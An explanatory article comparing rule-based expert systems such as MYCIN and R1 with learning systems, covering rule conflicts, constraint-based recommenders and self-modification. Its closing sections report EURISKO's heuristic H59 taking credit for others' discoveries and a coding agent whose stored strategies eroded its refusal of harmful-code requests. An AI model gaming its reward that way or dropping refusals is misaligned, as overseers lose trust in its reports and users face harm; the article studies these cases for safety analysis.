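# Rule-based expert systems with fixed knowledge bases: are they safer than learning systems?

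## What is a rule-based expert system, and what is a learning system?

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions about a case by applying rules that people wrote. The rules usually take the form "if these conditions hold, then draw this conclusion", and they record what specialists in a narrow field know, such as which drug suits which infection. A learned system can do similar work, but its builders supply examples, and a fitting procedure adjusts the program's behaviour to match them. The two kinds of system can differ in who or what wrote the knowledge, whether people can read it, whether it changes during use, and what the system can do. People often call rule-based systems safer because their rules are readable and fixed, but they tend to treat these four differences as one.

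The approach took shape at Stanford University, where Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL in the mid-1960s to help chemists work out the structure of unknown organic compounds from mass spectrometer data. Its successor, MYCIN, followed in the 1970s and advised physicians on antimicrobial drugs for infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, credits DENDRAL as the first AI program to put specialised knowledge ahead of general problem-solving methods. In 1978 the Digital Equipment Corporation and a group under John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University began R1, later renamed XCON, which configured orders for VAX computers. R1's first prototype had roughly 750 rules, according to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986).

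### Knowledge base, facts and inference engine

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, constraints and general facts about a domain, and the inference engine is the program that applies them. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) illustrates this separation with temperature conversion. A conventional program contains one instruction for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius and another for the reverse. A knowledge-based program contains the single statement C = (F − 32) × 5/9, and a general reasoning component uses it to derive either temperature from the other.

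Each time the system is used, it receives the facts of the case from outside, such as a patient's symptoms or a customer's order. Rule engines store these facts separately from the rules. Drools, a rule engine for business decisions, keeps facts in "working memory" and rules in "production memory", so called because "production rule" is the technical term for an if-then rule.

A small medical example shows the parts at work. Fox, in *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering*, gives two rules about anaemia, a condition in which the blood carries too little oxygen. With one more rule in front, to establish the anaemia from a blood test for the oxygen-carrying protein haemoglobin, they make a knowledge base of three:

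- **Haemoglobin rule:** if haemoglobin is low, then anaemia is present.
- **Iron rule:** if anaemia is present, then an iron supplement is needed.
- **Spleen rule:** if anaemia is present and the spleen is enlarged, then investigation is needed.

An enlarged spleen alongside anaemia may point to a significant disease, and Fox remarks that an iron supplement might then be quite inappropriate.

These are rules of thumb, and they don't represent what a spleen does or why its size matters. Rushby calls this surface knowledge, in contrast to deep knowledge, which includes a model of how the domain works. MYCIN also relied on surface knowledge. It had rules linking symptoms to diseases and treatments but, as Bobrow and colleagues point out, no physiological model of disease and no model of how a treatment cures.

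### Forward and backward chaining

Suppose a patient has low haemoglobin and an enlarged spleen. In forward chaining the engine starts from the facts and works towards conclusions:

1. Working memory holds two facts, "haemoglobin is low" and "the spleen is enlarged". The engine compares every rule with them. Only the haemoglobin rule matches, since nothing has yet established anaemia.
2. The haemoglobin rule fires, which means that the engine carries out its "then" part. Working memory now also holds "anaemia is present".
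3. The engine compares every rule again. The iron rule and the spleen rule both match.

In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, Davis and King name this loop of matching and firing the recognize-act cycle. Rules don't call each other directly. Only the contents of working memory determine which rules can fire next, so adding one fact can change every step that follows.

Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether investigation is needed. The engine looks for a rule whose conclusion answers it and finds the spleen rule, which requires anaemia and an enlarged spleen. Working memory contains nothing about anaemia, so anaemia becomes a subgoal. The haemoglobin rule can establish anaemia but needs a haemoglobin result. No rule concludes anything about haemoglobin, so the program prompts the user for the result. If it is "low", anaemia follows, and the program prompts for the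 state of the spleen. If that is "enlarged", the engine concludes that investigation is needed.

Forward and backward chaining use the same logic, but the programs behave differently. If the haemoglobin result had been normal, the backward-chaining program would have dropped that line of reasoning without prompting for information about the spleen. MYCIN worked mainly backward, so its builders sometimes described it as an evidence-gathering program.

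### When two rules apply

At the third step of the forward trace, two rules match, and they lead to different advice. An engine chooses among matching rules by a method called conflict resolution. If the program stops at its first recommendation, this method can change the advice even when the rules and facts stay the same. An engine that selects the earliest matching rule in the list fires the iron rule, and the patient gets a supplement. An engine that selects the most specific rule fires the spleen rule, which has more conditions, and the patient gets an investigation.

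Davis and King describe five criteria for choosing which rule to run, including order in the list and specificity. An engine may also rank the facts and favour the rule that matches the highest-ranked one, follow a separate network of precedence between rules, or favour whatever was most recently used or updated. MYCIN generally ran every rule relevant to a goal instead of choosing one, because in medicine it matters to collect all the relevant data and consider all the possibilities. Its rules also carried numbers for the strength of the evidence. The example would produce both recommendations if run that way, and a physician would have to notice that they conflict.

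In a working tool, the outcome can depend on details that no rule mentions. CLIPS, a language for writing rule-based programs, puts matching rules in a queue. According to CLIPS's *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, it orders them first by a priority number that the programmer can attach to each rule, then orders rules of equal priority by one of seven strategies. The "complexity" strategy would put the spleen rule before the iron rule, and "simplicity" would reverse them. The default strategy, "depth", favours the most recently activated rules, but it can't order these two because the same new fact ("anaemia is present") activates both at once. CLIPS then orders them arbitrarily, in a way that depends on how the current version implements rules, and the documentation warns programmers not to rely on that order. Upgrading the engine could therefore change a patient's advice even if the rules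 stayed the same.

The author of the rules can remove this conflict by adding "and the spleen is not enlarged" to the iron rule. This makes the exception visible in the rule itself, but in a knowledge base of thousands of rules, somebody has to notice each such pair. If authors rely on the order of the rules instead, a later rule may be right only because earlier rules have already dealt with certain cases, and its text doesn't show this. Davis and King call this implicit context. They mention psychological simulations that behaved very differently even though the only difference between them was that two rules had been swapped.

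Individual rules can be easy to read even when the behaviour of the whole rule base is hard to follow. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that medical experts examined and criticised individual rules without difficulty. Davis and King agree that single rules can be clear, but they found the step-by-step behaviour of a whole rule set often rather opaque, because a reader has to keep all of working memory in mind and scan every rule at each cycle. A physician can therefore judge whether the iron rule is sound medicine and still be unable to tell from the written rules when it will fire.

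### What "fixed" means

A knowledge base is fixed when the running program cannot change it. The engine reads the rules and writes only to working memory. People may still edit the rules between releases, and in successful systems they do so constantly. Ease of change was part of the original idea. MYCIN's builders considered the flexibility to take in new knowledge a defining feature of an expert system.

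The people who edit an expert system's rules are seldom the people who use the system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes an arrangement in which domain experts supply the knowledge, "knowledge engineers" help them put it into rules, and routine users only receive advice. At Digital, a group sorted reported problems with R1 into categories such as incorrect component descriptions and incomplete configuration knowledge, and each category of genuine fault had a named person responsible for correcting it. Programmers reportedly made the changes in a development environment and then transferred them to the production system. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 these edits had expanded R1 from about 750 rules originally to about 3,500.

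A rule base in if-then format can be fixed or changeable. CLIPS's *Evaluating a Construct within a String* documents a function named "build" that adds a new rule while the program runs, though the stripped-down "run-time" version of CLIPS lacks this function. In the 1970s, Donald Waterman wrote a rule-based program that learned by correcting itself. When one of its rules caused an error, the program inserted a new rule immediately before the faulty one, so that the new rule would take effect first. The designers decide whether a rule base is fixed, so anyone who wants to rely on its being fixed has to check that they made it so.

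Fixed rules also do not guarantee that the same input always produces the same output. In Drools, a stateless session discards its data after each run, so the result depends only on the rules and the data supplied for that run. A stateful session retains its data, so earlier inputs can change later results even though the knowledge base stays the same. In the documentation's fire-alarm example, a rule cancels the alarm once no fires remain, which it can do only because the session still holds the alarm that an earlier fire set off.

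### How a learned system gets its behaviour

Fox contrasts expert systems with the statistical programs that preceded them in medical diagnosis. Instead of rules, these programs store numbers, typically the probability of each symptom given each disease. They use a mathematical procedure such as Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each diagnosis from a patient's symptoms.

In an invented example, a hospital has records of 1,000 anaemic patients, of whom 100 turned out to have a serious disease. The spleen was enlarged in 60 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900. The disease was therefore present in 60 / (60 + 45), or about 57 per cent, of patients with an enlarged spleen, and in 40 / (40 + 855), or about 4 per cent, of those with a normal one. If the designers tell the program to recommend investigation whenever the probability of disease exceeds 20 per cent, it will do so only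 for anaemic patients with enlarged spleens. Its advice resembles that of the spleen rule, although nobody wrote a rule about spleens. The designers chose which features to count and where to put the threshold, and the program calculated the probabilities from the records.

Larger learned systems follow the same principle with far more numbers. A neural network often has millions or billions of parameters, which training adjusts in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the examples. A person can read every count in the hospital program and see what it means, but a single parameter in a large network usually has no such meaning on its own. Learned knowledge, like written knowledge, can be readable or hard to follow.

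Designers can freeze a learned system once training ends, and the resulting frozen model keeps the same parameters in use. An updating system keeps changing its own rules or parameters as new cases come in. Suppose the hospital program keeps counting, and a new clinic sends it the records of 200 anaemic patients with enlarged spleens, none of whom has the disease. The estimate falls to 60 / 305, just under 20 per cent, and the program no longer recommends investigation for a patient it would have referred the month before. If the new records reflect a real change in the hospital's patients, the update is an improvement, and a frozen copy would suffer from drift, a growing mismatch between a system and the conditions it is used in. If the clinic entered its diagnoses wrongly, the update is a fault, made without a programmer's involvement or a reviewer's approval.

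Unlike an updating system, a frozen model and a fixed rule base cannot alter their own knowledge in use, so people can test one version and know that the same version is running afterwards. Many arguments for the safety of fixed rules depend only on this property, so they apply equally to a frozen model. Arguments that fixed rules are safer because people wrote them or can read them need separate support.

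### Safety, verification and validation

Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, which is different from accuracy. A program that refers every anaemic patient for investigation is usually wrong and wastes money, but it may do less harm than one that gives correct advice for nineteen patients in twenty and recommends iron for the twentieth while a serious disease progresses.

Harm also depends on how the output is used. Rushby separates "decision aids", which advise a human operator, from "autonomous" systems, which control other equipment directly. He also repeats folklore from the field that users either follow a decision aid completely, which makes it an autonomous system with a human actuator, or ignore it. He offers no data for this. If it is even partly true, putting a person between the program and the patient gives less protection than it seems to.

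Engineers gather evidence about a system through verification and validation. Verification shows that the system meets its specification. In Rushby's account, it proceeds from the requirements through the design to the code, checking that each level fully implements the one above it and adds nothing else. Validation shows that the specification and the system fit the real need, and it usually involves running the finished program.

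Suppose the anaemia program's specification is "whenever anaemia and an enlarged spleen are both on record, recommend investigation and do not recommend iron." With the extra condition in the iron rule, the three rules meet this specification, and verification succeeds. But if nobody has examined a patient's spleen, working memory holds no fact about it. Many engines treat a missing fact as false, so the program would treat "the spleen is not enlarged" as true and recommend iron. Every rule would have worked as written. The fault is in the specification, which doesn't cover patients whose spleen hasn't been examined, and only validation could find it.

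## How do expert systems configure products and recommend them?

Configuration means combining parts into a product that works and suits a particular customer, while recommendation means choosing among existing products. R1, the program that configured VAX computers for Digital, used rules that gave the next step in assembling an order. Many later systems instead use constraints that describe acceptable products, and a general solver finds a product that satisfies them. The choice between rules and constraints affects what reviewers can check and what happens when a customer asks for something impossible or dangerous.

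### How R1 completed an order

Digital offered so many options that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Orders typically listed about 90 components and often omitted something the computer needed. R1 read each order, added or replaced components where necessary, and produced diagrams showing technicians where each part went.

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, describes the program as it stood in April of that year. A database held about eight properties, such as voltage or number of ports, for each of 420 components. Of the 772 rules, 480 contained knowledge about configuring VAX computers, and the rest did general work such as counting parts. R1 divided the job into six subtasks, much as human experts did:

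| Subtask | What R1 did | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Check the order | Replaced parts of the wrong voltage or frequency and added missing prerequisites | 196 |
| Fill the processor cabinets | Placed the processor, memory, adaptors and power supplies | 87 |
| Fill the expansion cabinets | Placed boxes, and the modules that control peripheral devices inside them | 256 |
| Assign panels | Matched connection panels to modules and devices | 30 |
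| Lay out the floor | Arranged cabinets and free-standing devices in a line | 61 |
| Choose cables | Selected cable types and lengths | 36 |

Another 106 rules generated the output.

Rules also controlled the order of the work. When a subtask was due, a rule added a label for it, called a "context", to working memory. Every rule's conditions included a context, so the engine could fire only the rules for the current subtask. One rule in each context had no other conditions and ended the subtask. Because the engine fired more specific rules first, this rule fired only when no other rule in that context could.

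R1 handled exceptions through the same preference. Four of its rules for power supplies, in simplified form, were:

- General rule: if a module is in a cabinet, its power supply would fit and an unused supply is available, install the supply.
- Missing-supply rule: if the module has no supply available, add one of the right voltage and frequency to the order.
- Adaptor rule: if the module is an adaptor for the unibus, a connection for peripheral devices, install the supply together with a particular voltage regulator.
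- Missing-regulator rule: if the module is a unibus adaptor and no such regulator is available, add one to the order.

For a unibus adaptor with both parts available, the general rule and the adaptor rule both match. The engine fires the adaptor rule because it is more specific, and that rule adds the regulator. Without the adaptor rule, the engine would have fired the general rule, and R1 would have continued without adding the regulator.

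Exceptions like this were the hardest knowledge to collect. Experts could describe the subtasks easily, but they couldn't list the exceptions on demand. They supplied the missing conditions when they saw R1 make a mistake, and often the conditions then seemed obvious. McDermott would copy the faulty rule and add a condition, sometimes writing further rules to gather the information the condition needed. According to his paper *The Formative Years*, R1 had about 250 rules in the demonstration version of April 1979 and about 750 that September. Bobrow and colleagues' figure of 750 for the first prototype seems to belong to the September version. McDermott estimated that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

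An exception that never arose during development could therefore stay missing. Even the exceptions that R1 did cover were tested unevenly. In 20 sample orders, R1 used an average of about 44 per cent of its rules per order, excluding those for output, and nearly a third of the rules didn't fire on any of them. Those runs couldn't have exposed an error in the action of an unused rule.

### Why R1 rarely had to backtrack

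A program backtracks when it undoes an earlier decision after reaching a dead end. McDermott expected R1 to need this. He planned for some rules to propose extensions to a partly built computer and for others to test and reject them, but the testing rules proved unnecessary. At almost every step, R1's rules contained enough knowledge to choose an extension that would still be acceptable at the end. McDermott calls this method Match and gives two conditions for it to work.

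The "correspondence condition" requires that the program can make each decision from the information available at that point. The "propagation condition" requires an order in which each decision affects only parts of the solution that are still open. The order mattered for tape drives, for example. Up to seven "slave" drives could share one "master" drive, and each massbus, a connection for peripheral devices, could take up to eight disk drives and master tape drives. R1 assigned slaves to masters before it filled the massbuses, because otherwise it might have needed another master and had no room for it.

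Placing modules on the unibus was the exception. The modules differed in size and power use, and R1 had to fit them into a limited number of boxes. This is a packing problem, and McDermott knew of no general way to solve it without search. Five constraints were firm:

- Each module needed a slot of the right type.
- All the modules in one backplane (the board that holds them) had to draw power from the same set of regulators.
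- Together, those modules could not exceed the regulators' power limits.
- Any panel space that a module needed had to be in the same cabinet.
- Any supporting modules had to fit nearby.

The remaining constraint, which McDermott calls "elastic", is that the modules should follow an ideal sequence, based on their priority and speed, as closely as possible. If there was enough space, R1 tried the ideal sequence. If that failed, it allowed small departures that saved space, and then larger ones. As a last resort, it added another box to the order and started again. R1 relaxed only the sequence, so it never exceeded a power limit to save a customer the cost of a box.

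R1's first arrangement of unibus modules worked in 18 of the 20 sample orders. The other two orders each took three attempts, and each rejected attempt used an average of 281 rule firings, compared with an average of about 1,056 for an entire order. McDermott acknowledges that the search method was not fully adequate, so R1 could presumably miss an arrangement that would have fitted. The customer would then have paid for an unnecessary box, but the computer would still have met the firm constraints.

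The Match method made R1 fast, but outside the unibus subtask it left R1 with no separate stage that tested finished work against a statement of what was acceptable. If a rule was wrong, the error went into the diagrams and a person had to find it, which is why Digital had experts inspect a set of configurations before relying on the program.

### From rules to constraints

Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, separates three kinds of knowledge: general facts about the domain, information about the particular problem, and knowledge of how to solve it, such as the order in which to make decisions. R1's rules mixed product facts with problem-solving instructions. The general power-supply rule, for example, implies that a module needs a supply and also specifies when the program should install one. To check R1's product facts, an engineer had to extract them from hundreds of such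 rules. Changing the rules also became harder as XCON grew.

Constraint-based systems keep product knowledge apart from the solving method. An early commercial example is PROSE, which AT&T used to configure telephone equipment. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describe a shelf with seven slots that two types of circuit pack have to share. If one type carries signals and the other monitors them, the constraint is:

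signal packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs

The program can apply this formula whichever packs are chosen first. If an engineer asks for one monitoring pack, the program can work out that at most six signal packs will fit. It can also use the formula to reject a customer's finished list of one monitoring pack and seven signal packs. PROSE generated configurations from a few requirements and also checked those that people had put together by hand.

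The separation helps safety because a product expert can review the constraints without following every step of the program. At AT&T, product experts helped inspect the knowledge base and often corrected misunderstandings. Reordering the constraints also doesn't change which configurations are acceptable, whereas swapping two production rules can change a program's advice. But using the same knowledge base to generate and check configurations doesn't independently check the knowledge itself. If the shelf really had six slots, PROSE would have produced impossible shelves and then passed them as valid.

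Translation can also introduce errors. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) describes configurators whose constraints are written by engineers in a modelling language and must be translated into executable form before a solver can run them. A reviewer who approves the original constraints therefore still needs evidence that the translation preserves their meaning.

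### The task stated formally

Configuration and constraint-based recommendation can share one mathematical form. Uta, Felfernig and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-based recommender systems*, a survey of 97 publications, write the task as (V, C, R):

- V is a set of variables v₁, …, vₙ. Each variable vᵢ has a finite domain, dom(vᵢ), which lists its possible values.
- C is a set of constraints that come from knowledge of the product.
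- R is a set of requirements that come from the customer.

A configuration assigns every variable a value from its domain and satisfies all the constraints in C and all the requirements in R. If no such assignment exists, C ∪ R (the constraints and requirements combined) is inconsistent.

Their running example is survey software with four variables. Three of them record whether the product includes A/B testing (comparing two versions of something), statistics and multiple-choice questions. The fourth is the licence price, either 0 or 100. Two values for each of four variables give 16 combinations, and five constraints reduce these to five products:

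1. A/B testing requires statistics.
2. A/B testing is not available with a free licence.
3. Multiple-choice questions are not available with a free licence.
4. A product with neither A/B testing nor multiple-choice questions has a free licence.
5. A free product must have at least one feature.

Suppose a customer requires A/B testing. Constraint 1 forces the solver to include statistics, and constraint 2 sets the licence price at 100. Only the multiple-choice questions feature is still undecided, and both of its values are acceptable, so two products qualify. In harder problems, the constraints determine fewer values, so the solver has to try a value, follow the consequences and backtrack if they contradict each other. McDermott had to find an order of decisions for R1 that avoided backtracking, but people who write constraints don't have to.

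Industrial configuration problems often don't specify the number of parts in advance. *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem* (2026) uses a test problem from Siemens in which "things" stand for electronic modules, "cabinets" for frames and "rooms" for racks. Each thing belongs to a person and must go in a cabinet, and each cabinet must go in a room. A cabinet can hold five things, a room can hold four cabinets, and no two people may share a cabinet or a room. A person with 21 things therefore needs at least five cabinets and two rooms, while two people with one thing each need two of each.

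Several families of solver can handle configuration problems. In *Hybrid Answer Set Programming*, Rühling (2025) cites a comparison for interactive configuration, where the user makes choices step by step. Clingo, a solver for a logic-based language, was as capable as any other system tested. Having different solvers can help with safety because engineers can run the same task on two of them and investigate any disagreement about whether a solution exists. This check wouldn't reveal an error in the constraints, since both solvers use the same ones.

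### Recommending from a catalogue

Customers tell a knowledge-based recommender what they need, and it compares their answers with stored information about the products. Collaborative filtering, a common learned approach, instead recommends what people with similar preferences liked. Uta and colleagues associate knowledge-based systems with infrequent purchases where a poor choice is costly, such as financial services. Past behaviour is of limited use for these purchases because a customer's needs may have changed completely since the last one.

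The recommender fits the form (V, C, R). Some variables in V describe the customer, such as willingness to take financial risks, and others describe the product. C includes filter rules that connect the two. In an example from Uta and colleagues, a high-risk financial service must not be recommended to customers who are unwilling to take much risk. The catalogue can also be a constraint, which requires the product's properties to match one of its rows. R comes from the customer's answers and wishes. Uta and colleagues draw on earlier work by Felfernig and Burke for this constraint-based approach.

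The recommender then ranks the remaining products. It can count their features, or score each product on qualities such as economy and weight the scores by how much each quality matters to the customer. If it applies the filter rules first, a high score cannot bring back an excluded product. For example, a cautious customer would not be shown a risky investment, even if it had the highest expected return in the catalogue.

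### When no product meets the requirements

Sometimes the filters leave nothing, and a helpful recommender then looks for requirements that the customer could give up. Suppose a shop sells four electric heaters:

| Heater | Price | Power | Splash-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | 2.0 kW | No |
| 2 | £55 | 2.5 kW | No |
| 3 | £90 | 1.2 kW | Yes |
| 4 | £110 | 1.5 kW | Yes |

A customer wants a heater for a bathroom. It should cost no more than £60, deliver at least 2 kW and be splash-proof. No heater meets all three requirements.

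The solver starts by looking for conflicts. A conflict set is a group of requirements that cannot all hold together with C, and it is minimal if removing any one of them resolves the clash. Uta and colleagues cite Junker for the detection of such sets. The heaters produce two minimal conflicts:

- {price, splash-proof}, because both splash-proof heaters cost more than £60.
- {power, splash-proof}, because both splash-proof heaters deliver less than 2 kW.

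Price and power don't conflict, since heaters 1 and 2 satisfy both.

Next, the solver looks for a diagnosis, a set of requirements whose removal resolves every conflict. In symbols, a diagnosis Δ is a subset of R for which (R − Δ) ∪ C is consistent. The solver can drop the splash-proof requirement, which appears in both conflicts, or drop both price and power. Both diagnoses are minimal, because restoring any dropped requirement would bring back a conflict. But {splash-proof} has one member and {price, power} has two, so a program that drops as few requirements as possible will recommend heater 1 or 2 for a bathroom, with a risk of electric shock. The solver makes this recommendation without any error, because its designers gave it a safety condition in the same form as a preference about price.

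The designers can correct this by moving the condition into C, as the constraint "if the room is a bathroom, the heater must be splash-proof". A diagnosis contains only members of R, so the solver can no longer drop the condition. But if R contains the customer's answer that the room is a bathroom, the solver can drop that answer instead. That would be the smallest diagnosis, and it would make heaters 1 and 2 acceptable again. The designers therefore have to protect both the safety constraint and the facts that trigger it. The only diagnosis left is then {price, power}, so the customer has to give up two wishes instead of one, and the program offers heaters 3 and 4.

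Giving safety a large weight protects it less reliably than this method. Uta and colleagues describe recommenders that use a customer's priorities to choose between diagnoses. In their software example, a customer who cares most about a free licence loses two features, while one who cares least about it pays and keeps them. Suppose the heater program assigns a penalty of 10 to dropping the splash-proof requirement, 6 to dropping price and 5 to dropping power. Dropping both price and power has a penalty of 11, so the program still drops the splash-proof requirement. A larger weight would fix this case, but enough additional preferences could outweigh it in another.

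Hard constraints must hold in every result, while soft constraints may give way. R1 treated its power limits as hard and its ideal module sequence as soft. SICONFEX, a Siemens program from 1985 for configuring operating systems, let users grade requirements by how desirable they were. Somebody has to decide which constraints are hard, and a constraint may not show why it exists. Some of PROSE's compatibility rules reflected the physical structure of the equipment, but others served marketing or made products easier to order. A designer who wants to relax the commercial rules needs a record of which rules prevent harm.

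A case-based recommender looks for the product most similar to the request and has no hard constraints unless its designers add them. In one of Uta and colleagues' examples, a customer who asks for A/B testing with a free licence gets the closest match, which has a paid licence. An unexpected fee does little harm, but the same method could choose heater 1 because it meets two of the three requirements. Designers can avoid this by filtering out unsafe products before measuring similarity. Uta and colleagues describe a similar check for medical services, in which a knowledge-based component confirms that a recommendation is compatible with the patient's state of health.

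### Explanations

An expert system's explanation facility shows users how the system reached a result. A rule-based program can produce explanations by recording the rules it fires. The anaemia program from the previous section could report that it inferred anaemia from a low haemoglobin result, and that it recommends investigation because the patient has both anaemia and an enlarged spleen. When it asks about the spleen, it could show the rule that uses the answer.

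A constraint solver may reach its result through a long search that means little to a customer, so its explanations usually refer to the customer's requirements. A camera recommender might explain that it chose a model with a high frame rate because the customer wants to photograph sport. When no product fits, the explanation comes from the conflict sets. The heater program could report that no splash-proof heater costs less than £60, and that none delivers 2 kW. R1 also had rules that left messages for people. If an order contained more than two memory controllers, R1 left out the extra ones and added a note telling the salesperson that the system permitted only two.

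Explanations improve safety mainly by letting customers catch wrong facts. If the heater program explains that it chose heater 1 for a living room, a customer who wants to heat a bathroom can correct it. This check matters more when a program interprets free text, as in newer recommenders that use a large language model for the conversation. A collaborative filter's explanation that "similar users also liked it" doesn't give the customer a fact like this to check.

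An explanation is much less likely to reveal a missing rule. Without the spleen rule, the anaemia program would recommend iron and correctly explain the iron rule, and only a reader who already knew about spleens would notice the problem. Explanations can also serve the seller. Uta and colleagues list persuading users to buy as one possible purpose of an explanation, alongside increasing trust and teaching users about the products. A seller could truthfully explain heater 1 by its price and power without mentioning water.

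### Refusing when nothing fits

Neumann's definition of a configuration task allows for any number of acceptable solutions, including none. If the shop stocked only heaters 1 and 2, no change to the customer's price or power requirements would produce a safe bathroom heater. The program should then recommend nothing and report which constraint rules out the stock. A solver that searches every possibility can establish that no solution exists. If it runs out of time first, a solution may still exist, so the program should report that outcome separately.

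Refusal protects people when doing nothing is safe. A customer can usually wait for a new heater, but a patient with a serious infection may not be able to wait for a program to find a drug that meets every constraint. For such patients, designers need to plan what follows a refusal, such as urgent referral to a specialist.

A program also cannot rule out a product because of a hazard missing from its knowledge base. Suppose heater 3 overheats when covered, and the customer intends to dry towels on it. If no variable records that use, the solver will still allow heater 3. Uta and colleagues report that transferring such knowledge from domain experts to a formal knowledge base remains a bottleneck across the field. One approach they describe is to ask experts simple questions, such as which products suit a customer with certain requirements, and generate the knowledge base from the answers.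 People could still read the resulting rules, and the designers could freeze them before use, but a program would have derived them from examples.

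## What does a ban on self-modification prevent?

A ban on self-modification stops a program from changing its own rules while it runs. The usual argument that this makes a rule-based system safer has three steps:

1. The program's output depends only on its rules, its inference engine and the input.
2. The running program cannot alter its rules.
3. Therefore, what people inspected at release is what runs afterwards.

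If this argument is right, one thorough inspection is enough for the life of a release. But its first step leaves out things many working systems depend on, and its second covers only changes the program itself makes.

### What can change while the rules stay the same

Some programs keep data between runs, as a stateful session in Drools does, so their output also depends on what happened earlier. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on a large language model whose parameters stayed fixed. The agent worked through a set of programming tasks for three rounds and saved the strategies it drew from its attempts. The researchers then sent it requests for harmful code, with the saved strategies included in its input. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 per cent before it had any saved strategies to 54.4 per cent, and the share of attacks that succeeded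 rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. These figures come from one agent and one set of requests, but they show that fixed parameters don't guarantee stable behaviour if the program around the model stores data from earlier tasks.

A ban on self-modification also doesn't cover changes to outside data tables. R1 looked up each component's properties in a database, and its rules used whatever values were there. Suppose a power regulator can supply 30 amps and each module draws 8, so the regulator can power three modules (24 amps) but not four (32 amps). If a clerk enters the module's current as 7 amps by mistake, the program calculates 28 amps for four modules and accepts them, even though its rules are unchanged and worked as written. A table of component facts is part of the knowledge base, so a company that keeps its rules fixed but lets staff edit the table every day doesn't have a fixed knowledge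 base.

The engine can change too, and an upgrade to CLIPS could switch the anaemic patient's advice even with the same rules.

People also edit the rules between releases, and a small edit can affect cases its author didn't consider. In an engine that gives priority to more specific rules, a new rule with an extra condition overrides the general rule in some cases. Earlier tests of the general rule then no longer apply to those cases.

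A fuller version of the first step would be:

output = E(K, T, s, x)

Here E is the engine, K the rules, T the data tables, s the stored state and x the input. A ban on self-modification keeps only K constant, and only until someone edits the rules. For the conclusion in step 3 to hold, the operator has to release E, K and T together as one tested version, and either clear s before each run or test the program with realistic values of s.

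### Four combinations

Whether people wrote the knowledge and whether it changes in use are separate matters, so there are four combinations:

| | Fixed in use | Changes in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by people** | R1 | EURISKO, which began with hand-written rules and revised them |
| **Learned from data** | A frozen model | Microsoft's chatbot Tay, as its makers described it; recommenders retrained on their users' choices |

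Comparisons between expert systems and machine learning usually set R1 against something like Tay. R1 used hand-written rules and didn't modify itself, while Tay learned from data and kept learning from its users, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. EURISKO, a rule-based system that modified its own rules, and frozen models, which learned from data but no longer change, help to separate the two differences.

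### EURISKO, a rule base that rewrote itself

Douglas Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford to discover new concepts and new rules of thumb, or heuristics. His earlier program AM had explored mathematics with heuristics that people wrote. AM did well at first but eventually stalled, apparently because it couldn't find new heuristics for the new areas it reached. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* explains that the new program stored its heuristics in the same format as everything else, so one heuristic could examine, change or create another. Each had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been, and the program generally preferred heuristics with a higher Worth.

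One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat couldn't at first see what made it so good. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers and so received credit for other heuristics' work.

This proved hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard that Lenat put there. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. A ban on self-modification likewise has to be stored where the program cannot write, because the program could change it if it were just another rule in a modifiable rule base.

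EURISKO created another heuristic that classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and called for their deletion. This heuristic was itself machine-made and happened to be among the first that EURISKO deleted, which stopped the deletions. If EURISKO had deleted them in a different order, it could have lost much of what it had learned.

EURISKO's changes to its own code went worse. Lenat had stored the program's control loop as data so that EURISKO could improve it, but he reports that its attempts always caused bugs. In another case, a heuristic recommended replacing a function with a faster one that could often do the same job, so EURISKO replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own Lisp code. EQUAL tests whether two structures have the same contents, while EQ, which is faster, tests roughly whether they are the same object in memory. The change occasionally improved the code, but most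 of the replacements caused bugs, because two separate lists with identical contents are EQUAL but not EQ.

Fixed rules would have prevented all of these faults, but not necessarily the behaviour that made EURISKO famous. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a tournament for a war game called Traveller, in which players design fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO couldn't alter those rules, and it won by finding loopholes in them. One rule said that a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. A constraint solver with a fixed knowledge base could find the same trick if someone asked it for the ship that best survives a hit. A powerful search exposes such loopholes when the rules don't quite match their writers' intent,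 whether or not the program can modify itself.

EURISKO also had human supervision. After about every 12 hours of running, Lenat went through its results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited the tournament win 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to the program. R1's rules changed year after year too, but Digital's programmers worked on each change outside the production system first. EURISKO's changes took effect before Lenat reviewed them, and H59 had risen almost to the top of the scale by the time he noticed it.

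### Tay and the evidence on updating

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages within a day, and Microsoft took it offline. People often cite Tay as proof that systems that learn in use are dangerous. Microsoft expected Tay to learn and, according to its *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), hoped that more interaction would make the program "better and better".

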